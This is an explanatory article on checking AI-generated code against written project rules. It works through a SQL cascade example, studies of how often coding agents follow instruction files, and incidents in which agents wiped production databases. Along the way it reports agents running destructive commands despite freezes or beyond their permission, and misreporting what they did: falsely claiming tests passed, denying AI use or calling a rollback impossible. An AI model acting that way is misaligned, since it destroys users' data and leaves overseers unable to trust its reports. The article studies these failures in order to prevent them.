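# Verifying generated code against stated constraints

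## Checking for defects and checking against a constraint

A constraint is a written rule, set by the people responsible for a system, about what its code must or must not do, such as "never run destructive operations against production data". Verifying generated code against stated constraints means establishing that code written by a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, follows these rules. The need for this has grown as models have taken over more of the work. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, describes tools that in 2026 edit files, install packages and run commands on their own, often with the developer's full permissions and little human oversight. As a result, the person who knows why a table's rows must not be deleted may never see the generated code that deletes them.

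A violation is code, or an effect of running it, that breaks a constraint, even if the code is otherwise correct. A conformance check is any procedure that decides whether code meets a given constraint, such as a person reading the code against the rule or a program comparing a database before and after a change. A defect scan searches code for known kinds of fault, without reference to the project's own rules. One such fault is the injection flaw, which lets an attacker's input run as a command. A conformance check can err by passing a violation, which is called a miss, or by reporting conforming code as a violation, which is called a false alarm.

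Defect scans and conformance checks answer different questions, and code can do well on either one while failing the other.

### A job that deletes old customers

For example, a shop might keep its records in a database. Each table holds one kind of record, one per row, so `customers` has a row for every customer and `orders` has a row for every order. A key is a column that identifies rows. Each customer has an id number, and each order includes the id of the customer who placed it, which links the two tables.

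The database also needs a rule for what happens to the orders when somebody deletes their customer. It can refuse the deletion. It can also apply a cascade, by which deleting a row in one table automatically deletes the rows in other tables that refer to it. The shop's database has a cascade. It came in with a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and normally runs once:

```sql
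ALTER TABLE orders
  ADD FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES customers (id)
  ON DELETE CASCADE;
```

The shop may erase customer records, but it must keep its orders for the accounts. `orders` is therefore a protected table, meaning that the constraint forbids deleting or overwriting its existing rows. The written rule, "never run destructive operations against production data", is less precise. "Production" here means the live system with its real records.

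Now a developer asks a language model for a nightly job that deletes customers who have been inactive for five years. The core of the result is two lines of SQL, the language in which programs address most databases:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_active < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '5 years';
```

The job has no security flaw. It takes no outside input, so an attacker can't inject anything, and it deletes exactly the customers that the developer described. Its tests also pass. They create one customer who was active last week and one who has been silent for six years, run the job, and check that only the second was deleted. Neither test customer has any orders, but on the live data the job removes 588 of the shop's 1,000,000 orders without an error message.

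Passing tests add little if the same model wrote both the job and the tests. OWASP warns that such a suite gives no independent assurance, and lists tests that assert the generated behaviour instead of the correct behaviour among the things to look for. The tests here are sound checks of the developer's request, but they don't check the constraint because it was never part of that request.

The word "orders" appears nowhere in the job. If the foreign key had no cascade, the database would have rejected the deletion of a customer who still had orders, and the same two lines would have ended in an error. The violation therefore occurs only when the code runs, and a reviewer can predict it only by reading the job, the old migration and the rule together. The rule also needs rewording. Read literally, it forbids deleting customers, which the shop allows, although losing the orders violates it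 under any reading.

Code can also have a defect without violating a constraint, such as a ban on deleting orders. Suppose a model writes a script that prints a monthly sales report and puts the database password directly in the source code. A defect scan should report this well-known security weakness, because anyone who obtains the file obtains the password. But the password belongs to a read-only account, so neither the script nor someone who steals the password can use it to delete an order.

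The two checks sometimes overlap. If the report script contained an injection flaw and connected through an account that could delete records, an attacker could use the flaw to delete orders. A defect scan that found the flaw would protect the orders table, but only because that type of flaw was on its list.

### What a defect scan compares code with

The usual list is the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *New to CWE* describes it as a community-developed list of common types of software and hardware weakness that could have security consequences. Each type has a number. The password in the report script is CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", and injecting commands into a database query is CWE-89. Some organisations also use the list to evaluate security tools.

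A scan covers only the weaknesses for which someone has written a working search. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran into this limit in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which compared seven AI tools, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3. They gave each tool 81 programming tasks, which produced 567 pieces of Python code, and looked for 12 weaknesses from the CWE's list of the 25 most dangerous. They scanned the code with CodeQL, a free analysis tool from GitHub. CodeQL turns source code into a database of facts about the code, such as the paths data takes through it. It then runs queries against that database, each aimed at a particular weakness.

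The existing queries found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses, and three of those six had no query at all. The researchers checked for these six by prompting GPT-4o with each piece of code and a description. GPT-4o reported 436 of the study's 995 findings, including 51 cases of SQL injection and 210 of poorly protected credentials.

Morkonda and colleagues checked the reported vulnerabilities by hand, but they acknowledge that their analysis may include false positives and false negatives, and they had no independent list of the faults present. The 436 findings are therefore not a count of proven CodeQL failures. The models they tested are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how much insecure code current models write. Its finding about coverage depends less on the models. A clean scanner report covers only the weaknesses that the scanner's queries can detect, which in this study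 were half of the target list.

More queries can close a gap of that kind, but they cannot cover the shop's rule, because the catalogue does not and could not contain it. CWE entries describe types of mistake that recur across many products, and deleting rows from an orders table is not one of them. Another company may be required to delete its orders after a fixed number of years, so a catalogue that listed the deletion as a weakness would be wrong for that company.

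MITRE's *CWE-710* comes as close to covering a project's own constraints as a general list can. It covers products that do not follow "certain coding rules for development", and one of the entries beneath it is titled "Use of Prohibited Code". Each project's developers have to specify which rules apply and which code is prohibited. MITRE discourages filing real vulnerabilities under CWE-710 because the entry is too general.

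The catalogue's notes also explain why cases like the nightly job are hard to detect. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors* applies the term to problems that require domain knowledge or "business rules" to distinguish from legitimate behaviour. The note says automatic analysis may not detect them easily because the operations involved produce no clear code-level error. Deleting an inactive customer is legitimate in most shops, and it would be in this one if the customer's orders were kept.

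Some catalogue entries can be checked only against rules that the project supplies. In an O'Reilly article, a developer of code-review software gives the example of a web service that lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data. The code handles its inputs properly and its database query is safe. The defect falls under CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", but a scanner cannot detect it unless somebody has written down that only administrators may delete. The developer also claims that about half of all security defects are violations of intent, which no tool can find from the code alone. That figure is only a rough indication, since it rests largely on a 2006 textbook's rule of thumb that security defects divide evenly between coding bugs and design flaws.

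Scanning tools can still be useful for checking constraints. According to MITRE's entry on coding rules, automated tools can detect violations of many coding standards, and a team can write a CodeQL query for a rule of its own. The same tool then performs a conformance check. Defect checks and conformance checks differ in what they compare the code with, and somebody has to supply the project's constraints for a conformance check.

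### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A written constraint has no effect on code unless something acts on it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, learned this while building an app with the coding agent on Replit, a service that creates software from plain-language requests. A coding agent is a language model with tools that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

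The project had an instruction file, `replit.md`, a text file in the repository containing the project's rules for coding agents. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it forbade changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and actions. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

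The agent ran `npm run db:push` anyway, and the production database lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The command's name doesn't suggest deletion. Commands like it change a database to match the structure defined in the code, and *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by Prisma, whose own product includes such a command, explains that they delete any data that no longer fits. They are meant for development, but Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, so a development command could reach live records.

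The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a later post in which he said the rollback had worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that Fortune reproduces. He announced that Replit would separate development from production databases, and Replit's *Development and production* now describes a separate production database for each published app.

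Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, but this explanation is weak evidence of why the command ran, because the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

The incident involved commands that an agent ran, and nobody had submitted code for review, so it is not evidence of how well any review method works. It is relevant to generated code because the rule existed as text in a file and in the conversation, which might or might not influence the model's output. No procedure compared the command with the rule before the command took effect. The shop is in the same position if its constraint sits in an instruction file while its reviewers look at scan reports and test results. One incident can't establish how often models break written rules, but it shows that a rule's presence in the model's instructions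 is not evidence that the resulting code follows it.

### A fault in Gson that a requirement exposed

Gson is Google's Java library for reading and writing JSON, a text format for data. A JSON object pairs keys with values, as in `{"a":1,"b":2}`, and the input is ambiguous if a key appears twice. According to Google's notes, version 2 rejects duplicate keys, but it failed to do so for one kind of input.

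Gson's check for duplicate keys was faulty. In Java, storing a value under a key returns the key's previous value, or `null` ("no value") if the key is new. Gson stored each pair as it read it and raised an error if the returned value was not `null`. Given `{"a":null,"a":1}`, it stored `null` under `a`, then got that `null` back when it stored 1, just as it would for a new key. It therefore accepted the duplicate and kept the value 1. *Fix duplicate key detection when first value is null* (andrewstellman, 2026) corrects this by first checking whether the key is already present.

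The developer who gave that account also wrote the O'Reilly article, and he used his own tool, the Quality Playbook, to find the fault. The tool has a language model list the behaviour that each source file is meant to provide. The model then derives requirements from that list and the project's documentation, and looks for listed behaviour that no requirement covers. For Gson, the material included four discussion threads, some from 2016, in which users had raised the handling of `null`. A review of the code against the derived requirements flagged the comparison with `null`, and a failing test confirmed the fault.

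All 4,589 of the library's existing tests passed with the correction in place, so none of them depended on the old behaviour. A Google maintainer still hesitated because other programs might. He merged the change on 5 April 2026, after Google's internal tests showed no problems with it. His caution was reasonable because, without the rule that Gson rejects duplicates, accepting one would be ordinary behaviour that a user could fairly rely on.

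The case is limited as evidence because the author has an interest in the result, since he built the tool and filed a patent application on aspects of the method, and because one success can't establish how often the method misses faults. The faulty lines raise an error with the words "duplicate key", from which an attentive reader could have inferred the intention, so his suggestion that analysis of the code alone might never have found the fault is open to doubt. But the fault had survived years of testing and review, and it was found when somebody compared the code with a statement of what it was supposed to refuse. In Gson's case, a model had to assemble much of that statement from old discussions. The shop already has its rule in writing, though the wording doesn't settle what counts as "destructive".

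## How often generated code breaks written constraints

Reviewers need at least a rough idea of how often agents break written rules to decide how much effort to spend checking conformance. Published measurements range from agents that followed a rule in nearly every run to agents that never followed one. The measurements also differ in what the rule required and what counted as following it.

### One rule in four wordings

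Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a single rule that a program can check. It required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the opening line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways. One was a direct order beginning "Add the comment", and another added the reason that an audit system uses the marker to find functions an agent has touched. The other two were a conditional beginning "If you add or modify a Python function" and a prohibition beginning "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

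The researchers took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had an instruction file and added one version of the rule as the file's last line. They ran each task three times with each version, on four combinations of a model and a harness (software, such as Claude Code, that gives the model tools and loads the instruction file). A session complied only if every function the agent touched had the comment. Sessions in which the agent touched no function did not count.

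| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The best combination still failed in more than a fifth of sessions, even though one short line satisfies the rule. In all three combinations where the rule's wording made a statistically significant difference, agents followed the conditional less often than either form of the order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether its own action meets the condition. No single wording was best everywhere. Giving a reason raised compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for claude-sonnet-5 and made no difference for claude-opus-5.

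The prohibition did very badly on claude-sonnet-5, but its 70.7% on claude-opus-5 does not differ significantly from the result for any other wording, so the figures don't support a general claim that agents ignore the word "never". The tested sentence was also a prohibition only in its grammar. An agent obeys it by adding a comment, just as it obeys the direct order, whereas "never delete rows from `orders`" requires the agent not to do something. And because the study used one sentence per wording, it can't separate the effect of prohibiting from that of the awkward phrasing "never ... without".

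The paper lists other limits of the design. Tasks from the same repository share code and an instruction file, so the results may look more certain than they are. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked only in a harness called qwen-code, so their very low scores could come from the models, the harness or the pairing.

The all-or-nothing criterion also makes agents look worse than a count of functions would. If an agent gets the comment right for 95% of functions, independently each time, and edits five functions in a session, it gets all five right in only about 77% of sessions. But the strict count is the useful one for a rule about data, because a single deletion is enough to lose the orders.

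### Keeping one rule and keeping all of them

An instruction file usually contains several rules, and an agent is less likely to keep all of them than any one. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, compliance with individual rules ranged from 79.75% to 85.64% on OctoBench, a benchmark for agents that work on whole repositories. If an agent kept each of five rules at those rates, and its failures were independent, it would keep all five in only 32% to 46% of sessions.

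In *CIFE*, Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025) gave 14 models 1,000 Python tasks, with an average of seven constraints written into each request. Typical constraints were to use a particular library or to round the result to two decimal places. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the code satisfied each constraint.

GPT-4o satisfied 92% of the constraints in an average task, but it satisfied every constraint in only 66% of tasks. The best model, o3-mini, reached 97% and 84%, and the small Granite-3.1-2B reached 69% and 18%. GPT-4o's code was both correct and fully compliant in 48% of tasks, and o3-mini's in 72%.

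GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in 66% of tasks. If its failures had been independent, with seven constraints per task, the figure would have been about 58%. The difference suggests that failures cluster somewhat, perhaps because some tasks are harder than others. A reviewer who finds one broken rule in a change therefore has some reason to look harder for another. Gunnu and colleagues also found that the models did worst on constraints about security, privacy and efficiency, and that most models did worse as the number of constraints grew.

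The scores in *CIFE* are out of date because the models are old. They also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which generated many of the constraints and judged the answers, and model judges make errors. The gap between the two ways of counting is more likely to persist with newer models because it follows largely from arithmetic. An average also serves the shop poorly because it counts every constraint equally, so a wrongly rounded number and a lost `orders` table would each be one failure out of seven.

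### Rules that require restraint

The shop's constraint forbids an action. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports much worse results for such rules. Many open-source projects now have written rules about contributions from language models. Some ban such contributions. Others require the contributor to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a human.

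RepoComplianceBench is a benchmark built from 106 issues in 49 repositories that had written rules. Each issue described a fault for an agent to fix and tested whether the agent followed one rule. Four agents worked on a copy of the repository whose history stopped before the fix. Each had to produce a set of changes and a description for the project's maintainers. A program checked the facts it could read directly from the record of the run, and a language model judged the rest against human-written rubrics.

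When the harness did not load the rule automatically, the agents rarely looked for it, opening the relevant policy file 12 times in 347 runs. Those runs contained 248 violations, 242 of them by agents that had never opened the file. Projects often put such rules in `CONTRIBUTING.md`, which human contributors know to read, but a rule there may never reach the model.

After a violation, the researchers sent the agent one message that named the broken clause and asked for a correction. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that complied without help, followed by the percentage that complied either without help or after the message.

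| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 54 / 97 | 4 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 42 / 90 |
| Disclose the use of AI | 23 / 81 | 17 / 55 | 40 / 96 | 37 / 97 |
| Submit no AI-written work | 0 / 13 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 23 |
| Leave a step to a human | 0 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing rules that add a step from rules that demand restraint. Running a test or adding a line of disclosure extends the agent's work, while withdrawing a contribution undoes it and handing a step to a human leaves the task unfinished. They suggest that training may reward agents for completing tasks and never for stopping, though they present this as a hypothesis for later work.

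The researchers also quoted the rule in the instruction file that the harness loads at the start. GPT-5.5 then declined banned work in 3 of 30 runs, while the other agents still never declined. Disclosure improved for three of the four agents. But quoting the rule had little effect on the required checks, which GPT-5.3-Codex ran in 1 of 25 runs without the quote and 2 of 26 with it. After the message about the violation, the same model ran the checks in all 27 runs where it had skipped them.

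For rules that add a step, checking the finished work against the rule and reporting the failure worked better than stating the rule in advance. This was an idealised conformance check. The benchmark supplied a message that named the exact clause, whereas a real check would sometimes miss the violation or raise a false alarm.

Each percentage is based on few runs. Most combinations of agent and rule had 25 to 30 valid runs, and the rule about leaving a step to a human had 9 or 10. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and zero out of 9 with a rate as high as 33.6%. Yang and colleagues treat a change of one or two runs as noise, which weakens their suggestion that stronger models resist withdrawal more. That suggestion rests partly on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. Their abstract also claims that agents never refused under any condition,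 but agents did refuse or withdraw in a handful of runs.

A ban on AI contributions is also stricter than the shop's constraint. An agent asked to fix a fault can obey the ban only by declining the whole request, whereas the clean-up job can comply by deleting only the inactive customers who have no orders. The near-zero rates are more relevant when a developer directly requests something the constraint forbids, such as emptying the `orders` table to save space.

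Some agents only appeared to comply. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as Claude, another company's model. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part, or wrote that all tests had passed when the command log contained no matching test. A check that looked only for a disclosure or a statement about tests would have missed these violations. The researchers caught them by comparing the agents' claims with records of what they had run.

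### Developers' tests of destructive actions

OpenAI has a test that involves a risk to data, unlike the cases of a marker comment or a contribution policy. It describes the test in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains the problem behind the test. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while the agent was working. An ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" could also lead to a command that permanently deletes files.

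OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. It then measured how well models preserved a user's changes and avoided destructive actions. On a scale where 1 is perfect avoidance, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76.

For the next model, OpenAI kept the training with conflicting edits and added instructions to its command-line tool for the model to clarify such conflicts with the user before going on, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, gives the resulting score as 88%. Some of the rise from 76% may come from the added instructions, so a team that uses the same model in a different harness may not see the full improvement.

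OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company used extra cautionary prompts in earlier evaluations. It trained the three GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even without those prompts. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.83, the cheaper Terra 0.81 and the small, fast Luna 0.73, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Sol's score is not comparable with the 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the conditions changed between the two system cards. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, because OpenAI does not state which prompt that model received.

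A model can also get a high avoidance score by doing little, since an agent that makes no changes can't destroy anything. When OpenAI also required models to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, so each either overwrote something or failed the task in more than half of the cases.

OpenAI deliberately placed the user's changes and data where the agent was likely to overwrite them, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that the agent destroys something in one of every six ordinary sessions. The test also centres on edits in the agent's workspace rather than rows in a live database, and OpenAI does not mention giving the agent a written project rule to follow. The scores measure how careful the agent is in general, which helps the shop only to the extent that this care covers a rule the model has just learned.

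To test behaviour closer to normal use, OpenAI replayed parts of its staff's coding sessions using the new model, Sol, and simulated tools. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly oppose more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's examples of such actions include deleting data from cloud storage without approval. The company describes the absolute rates as low.

In one case from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find machines with those names, so it treated the permission as covering similar ones and ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that work on one of them might have been lost.

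The newest figures are better, but they are relative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but it does not state the underlying rate. Those flags cover many kinds of behaviour besides deletion. In separate tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

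### A starting estimate for the `orders` table

None of these figures measures how often agents break a written ban on destroying data. Tsuchida and colleagues tested a written rule with nothing at stake, Yang and colleagues tested restraint at the level of whole contributions, and OpenAI tested destruction without a stated project rule. Still, several results for strong models fall in a similar range. Claude-opus-5 failed in 22% to 36% of sessions, depending on the wording. The agents in OctoBench broke individual rules 14% to 20% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 12 and 17 points below perfect avoidance.

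The resemblance may be partly accidental, because the studies count different things. Still, a reviewer with no better information could reasonably start by assuming a chance of between one in ten and one in three that a generated change will break a constraint it has a real opportunity to break. Tsuchida and Yang's results give reason to start much higher for a weaker model or for a request that directly conflicts with the constraint.

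The condition about opportunity matters a great deal because most changes to a shop's code don't touch its orders. Suppose agents write 200 changes a month, and five of them delete or alter customer or order records. If one of those five breaks the constraint, 99.5% of the month's changes still conform, but that percentage mostly counts changes that could not have done any harm. The reviewer does better to find the five changes and check them closely than to spread the same effort over all 200.

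The nightly job would be easy to leave out of the five, and the published rates may be too favourable for a case like it. In the marker-comment experiment, the agent could see that it was editing a Python function, so it could tell that the rule applied. In the shop, an agent that intends to keep the constraint can still break it if it does not know about the cascade.

The wording of the shop's rule adds to the risk. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour in coding sessions to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" it. An agent that treats deleting inactive customers as the routine clean-up its user requested could conclude that the shop's ban on "destructive operations" does not apply.

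## What makes a constraint checkable

The vague wording of the shop's rule is a problem for reviewers as well as for agents, because two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same job.

In requirements engineering, the discipline of stating what a system must do, an older standard called IEEE 830 defines a software requirement as verifiable if "a cost-effective finite process exists" to show that the software meets it, as Bail (2008) reports in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has separate clauses on the characteristics of individual requirements and on the language for writing them.

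"Finite" rules out procedures that never end, such as trying the nightly job on every possible database. Whether a check is "cost-effective" depends on what is at stake. Comparing a million orders before and after a change takes little effort relative to the harm of losing some of them. The shop's constraint is checkable once somebody can describe, before seeing any code, a series of steps that ends in a pass or a fail.

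In 2009, Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published the *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax* (EARS), a set of sentence patterns for requirements. The basic pattern is "The system shall ...". Requirements that apply only in some circumstances start with "While" for a state, "When" for an event, "If" for an unwanted event, or "Where" for an optional feature. A writer who follows the patterns has to name the system that must act and the circumstances in which it must, but can still use vague terms. "While connected to production, the clean-up job shall perform no destructive operations" follows the pattern without defining "connected to production" or "destructive operations". Wording that suits a checker may also suit an agent less well, since conditional wordings tended to do worse than direct orders in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues.

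### Seven questions for a constraint

A reviewer who tries to write down the steps of a check for the shop's rule soon finds out what is missing from it.

| Question | Answer in the original rule | A possible answer for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Which code? | None | Every scheduled job and every migration |
| Which effect? | "Destructive operations" | Deleting, emptying, dropping or overwriting |
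| On which objects? | "Data" | The existing rows of `orders` |
| In which environment? | "Production" | Every database that the code can reach |
| Observed where? | None | In the saved rows of the table |
| With what exceptions? | "Never" | Changes that a named person has approved |
| What evidence settles it? | None | The code's SQL, the list of cascades, a comparison of the rows |

Which code a rule covers is easy to overlook because human readers infer it from the document's layout. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns instruction files into executable checks. In one example, the line "Use pytest" (a tool for testing Python code) appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". A check built from the line alone would also require pytest for the frontend, so ContextCov uses a language model to rewrite each rule together with its headings. The tool addresses only rules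 that are already specific enough to enforce. Sharma argues that no tool can reliably enforce an underspecified rule without asking what its author meant.

Whether a run breaks a rule can depend on where the run is observed. A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a job deletes an order and then cancels the transaction, the table stays as it was. The job has broken a rule about the commands a program may send to the database, but not a rule about the saved rows. The nightly job breaks only the rule about rows, because it deletes from `orders` through the cascade and sends no command that mentions that table.

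### Why "production" may not appear in the code

The environment is often the hardest of these questions, because programs usually learn which database to use only when they start. They read a connection string, a line of text with the database's address, user name and password. The manual for Prisma, a toolkit that manages the structure of an application's database, recommends these settings:

```ts
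datasource: {
  url: env("DATABASE_URL"),
  shadowDatabaseUrl: env("SHADOW_DATABASE_URL"),
}
```

Each line names a variable whose value comes from the machine or from a `.env` file, a text file of settings that developers normally keep out of the repository. The same code may change a scratch database on one laptop and the live one on another, and a reviewer can't tell from the code which database it will change.

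On 28 July 2026, a developer lost a live database, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database structure of a personal project hosted on Supabase, and the developer had given it access to production. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

Prisma uses a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, to work out what structure a folder of migrations produces. It wipes the shadow database, replays every migration in it and inspects the result. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but some hosting services don't allow that, and there the user has to supply an address. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that giving the same address for the real and the shadow database might delete all the data. The agent gave the production address as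 the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Prisma then began rebuilding the database structure from the project's migrations, which were out of date. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that two tables did not come back because the old migrations had never contained them. The others came back without their data, which included users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the material.

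The developer confirmed the loss on Reddit and said it took less than ten minutes. The technical details come from secondary accounts, but other people have described the same mistake first-hand. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published 18 days before the Supabase incident, reconstructs how an agent on the company's own team wiped its production database. The session record contains the full command, with the production address in both places. Just before running it, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes", and afterwards it reported that production was healthy. The first user to log back in, 72 seconds after the command, got a new, empty account. The credentials came from a `.env` file left over from an earlier debugging session.

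People make this mistake without an agent too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes typing the command with the production address and losing every table of a live business system.

These cases also show that a constraint can miss the effect it is meant to forbid if it names a particular operation or command. Wisp found almost no deleted rows in the database's own statistics because Prisma had dropped and recreated the tables instead of deleting their rows, so the command would not have violated a ban on `DELETE`. Banning particular commands has a similar weakness. Since August 2025, Prisma has blocked coding agents from running `prisma migrate reset --force` without the user's consent, but both agents caused the damage with a different command, whose name suggests a harmless comparison.

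A file outside the code can determine whether a command affects live resources, even when the connection string is correct. Alexey Grigorev managed his websites with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys servers and databases and uses a state file to list the resources it controls. Fortune (2026) traces the loss of his live site to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the state file was missing, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev had Claude Code identify the duplicates, then supplied the missing file. Claude Code ran Terraform's "destroy" operation, which now covered the live setup and removed a database with two and a half years of records.

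Software can check a database's identity at run time. According to Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the current version of its structure, and a migration runs only if it finds the exact version it was written for. Madden, who writes for Prisma, lists a wrong `.env` file among the mistakes that this check stops. But the check stops that mistake only if the intended database and the one the file points to are at different versions, because a production database and an up-to-date copy of it carry the same marker. To tell them apart, a team has to store something that differs, such as a row that reads "production", and make sure that the row is changed whenever the database is copied.

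The other solution is to remove the word from the constraint. If no job may delete orders in any database, a reviewer does not need to know which database the job will reach. This rule also forbids some harmless deletions on test copies, but there is a theoretical reason to accept that kind of loss.

### What no checker can decide

Suppose the shop wanted a program that reads any code and decides, always correctly, whether running it would ever delete an order. Nobody can write such a program. To see why, take any program P that doesn't touch the database, and put a deletion after it:

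```python
run(P)
delete_one_order()
```

The combined program deletes an order if P finishes and deletes nothing if P runs forever. A perfect checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, whatever P is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what programs compute for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text alone, such as whether a file contains the word `DELETE`, which a checker can easily decide. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them, far too many to go through.

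Rice's theorem means that any checker of behaviour will, on some programs, miss a violation, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. Correct answers about particular programs are still possible. For example, anyone who knows about the cascade can see that the nightly job deletes orders.

The usual way round this is to forbid more than necessary. Let K be the set of programs that keep the original constraint. The reviewer looks for a stricter rule, kept by a set of programs S, that meets two conditions. A program must be able to decide whether any given code belongs to S, and every program in S must also belong to K:

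S ⊆ K

When a constraint is replaced by a stricter rule, any code that passes the rule also satisfies the constraint, but the rule rejects some code that satisfies the constraint too. For example, suppose the constraint is that a script must not delete orders, and the rule is that its text must not contain a command to delete them. A script with a delete command that never runs, because its condition is never true, satisfies the constraint but fails the rule.

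Wisp already had a rule of this form for its automated deployments, which could run only two Prisma commands, `migrate deploy` and `migrate status`. Many other commands would have been harmless, but a list of two is easy to check, and neither command needs a shadow database. The agent ran its command from a developer's machine, where the list did not apply.

A rule can be easy to decide and still fail the second condition. Madden describes an option in Prisma 8 that rejects any `DELETE` without a `WHERE`, the part of the command that selects rows. This stops a common way of emptying a table by accident. The `DELETE` in the nightly job has a `WHERE`, so it passes and deletes the 588 orders.

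For generated code, it is usually worth using a strict rule that rejects some harmless code in order to miss fewer violations. When the rule rejects harmless code, the developer can get another version from the model in minutes, whereas a missed violation can lose the shop its orders. Strict rules become less useful if false alarms are so frequent that developers start approving flagged code without checking it.

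### Violations that a finite run can show

Whether anybody can catch a violation by running the code depends on the kind of constraint. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider describe a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that are acceptable. A property is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable again. In symbols, with σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i states and β for any continuation:

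σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P

"No job ever deletes an order" is a safety property. If order 4127 is in the table at one step and gone at the next, the run up to that step proves the violation. Restoring the order later doesn't undo the violation.

A liveness property is one that any finite execution can be extended to satisfy. For example, no finite record can prove a violation of "The shop eventually erases every customer who asks for it", because however long a customer has waited, the erasure could still happen. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so the author of a constraint can often separate out the part that a test can refute. In practice, the simplest way to make a liveness constraint checkable is to add a deadline. "The shop erases the customer within 30 days" is a safety property, because a record that runs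 to day 31 shows whether the shop complied.

Even for safety properties, test runs are better at revealing violations than at ruling them out. One run can prove that the job deletes orders, but however many runs finish without deleting any, the job might still do so with other data.
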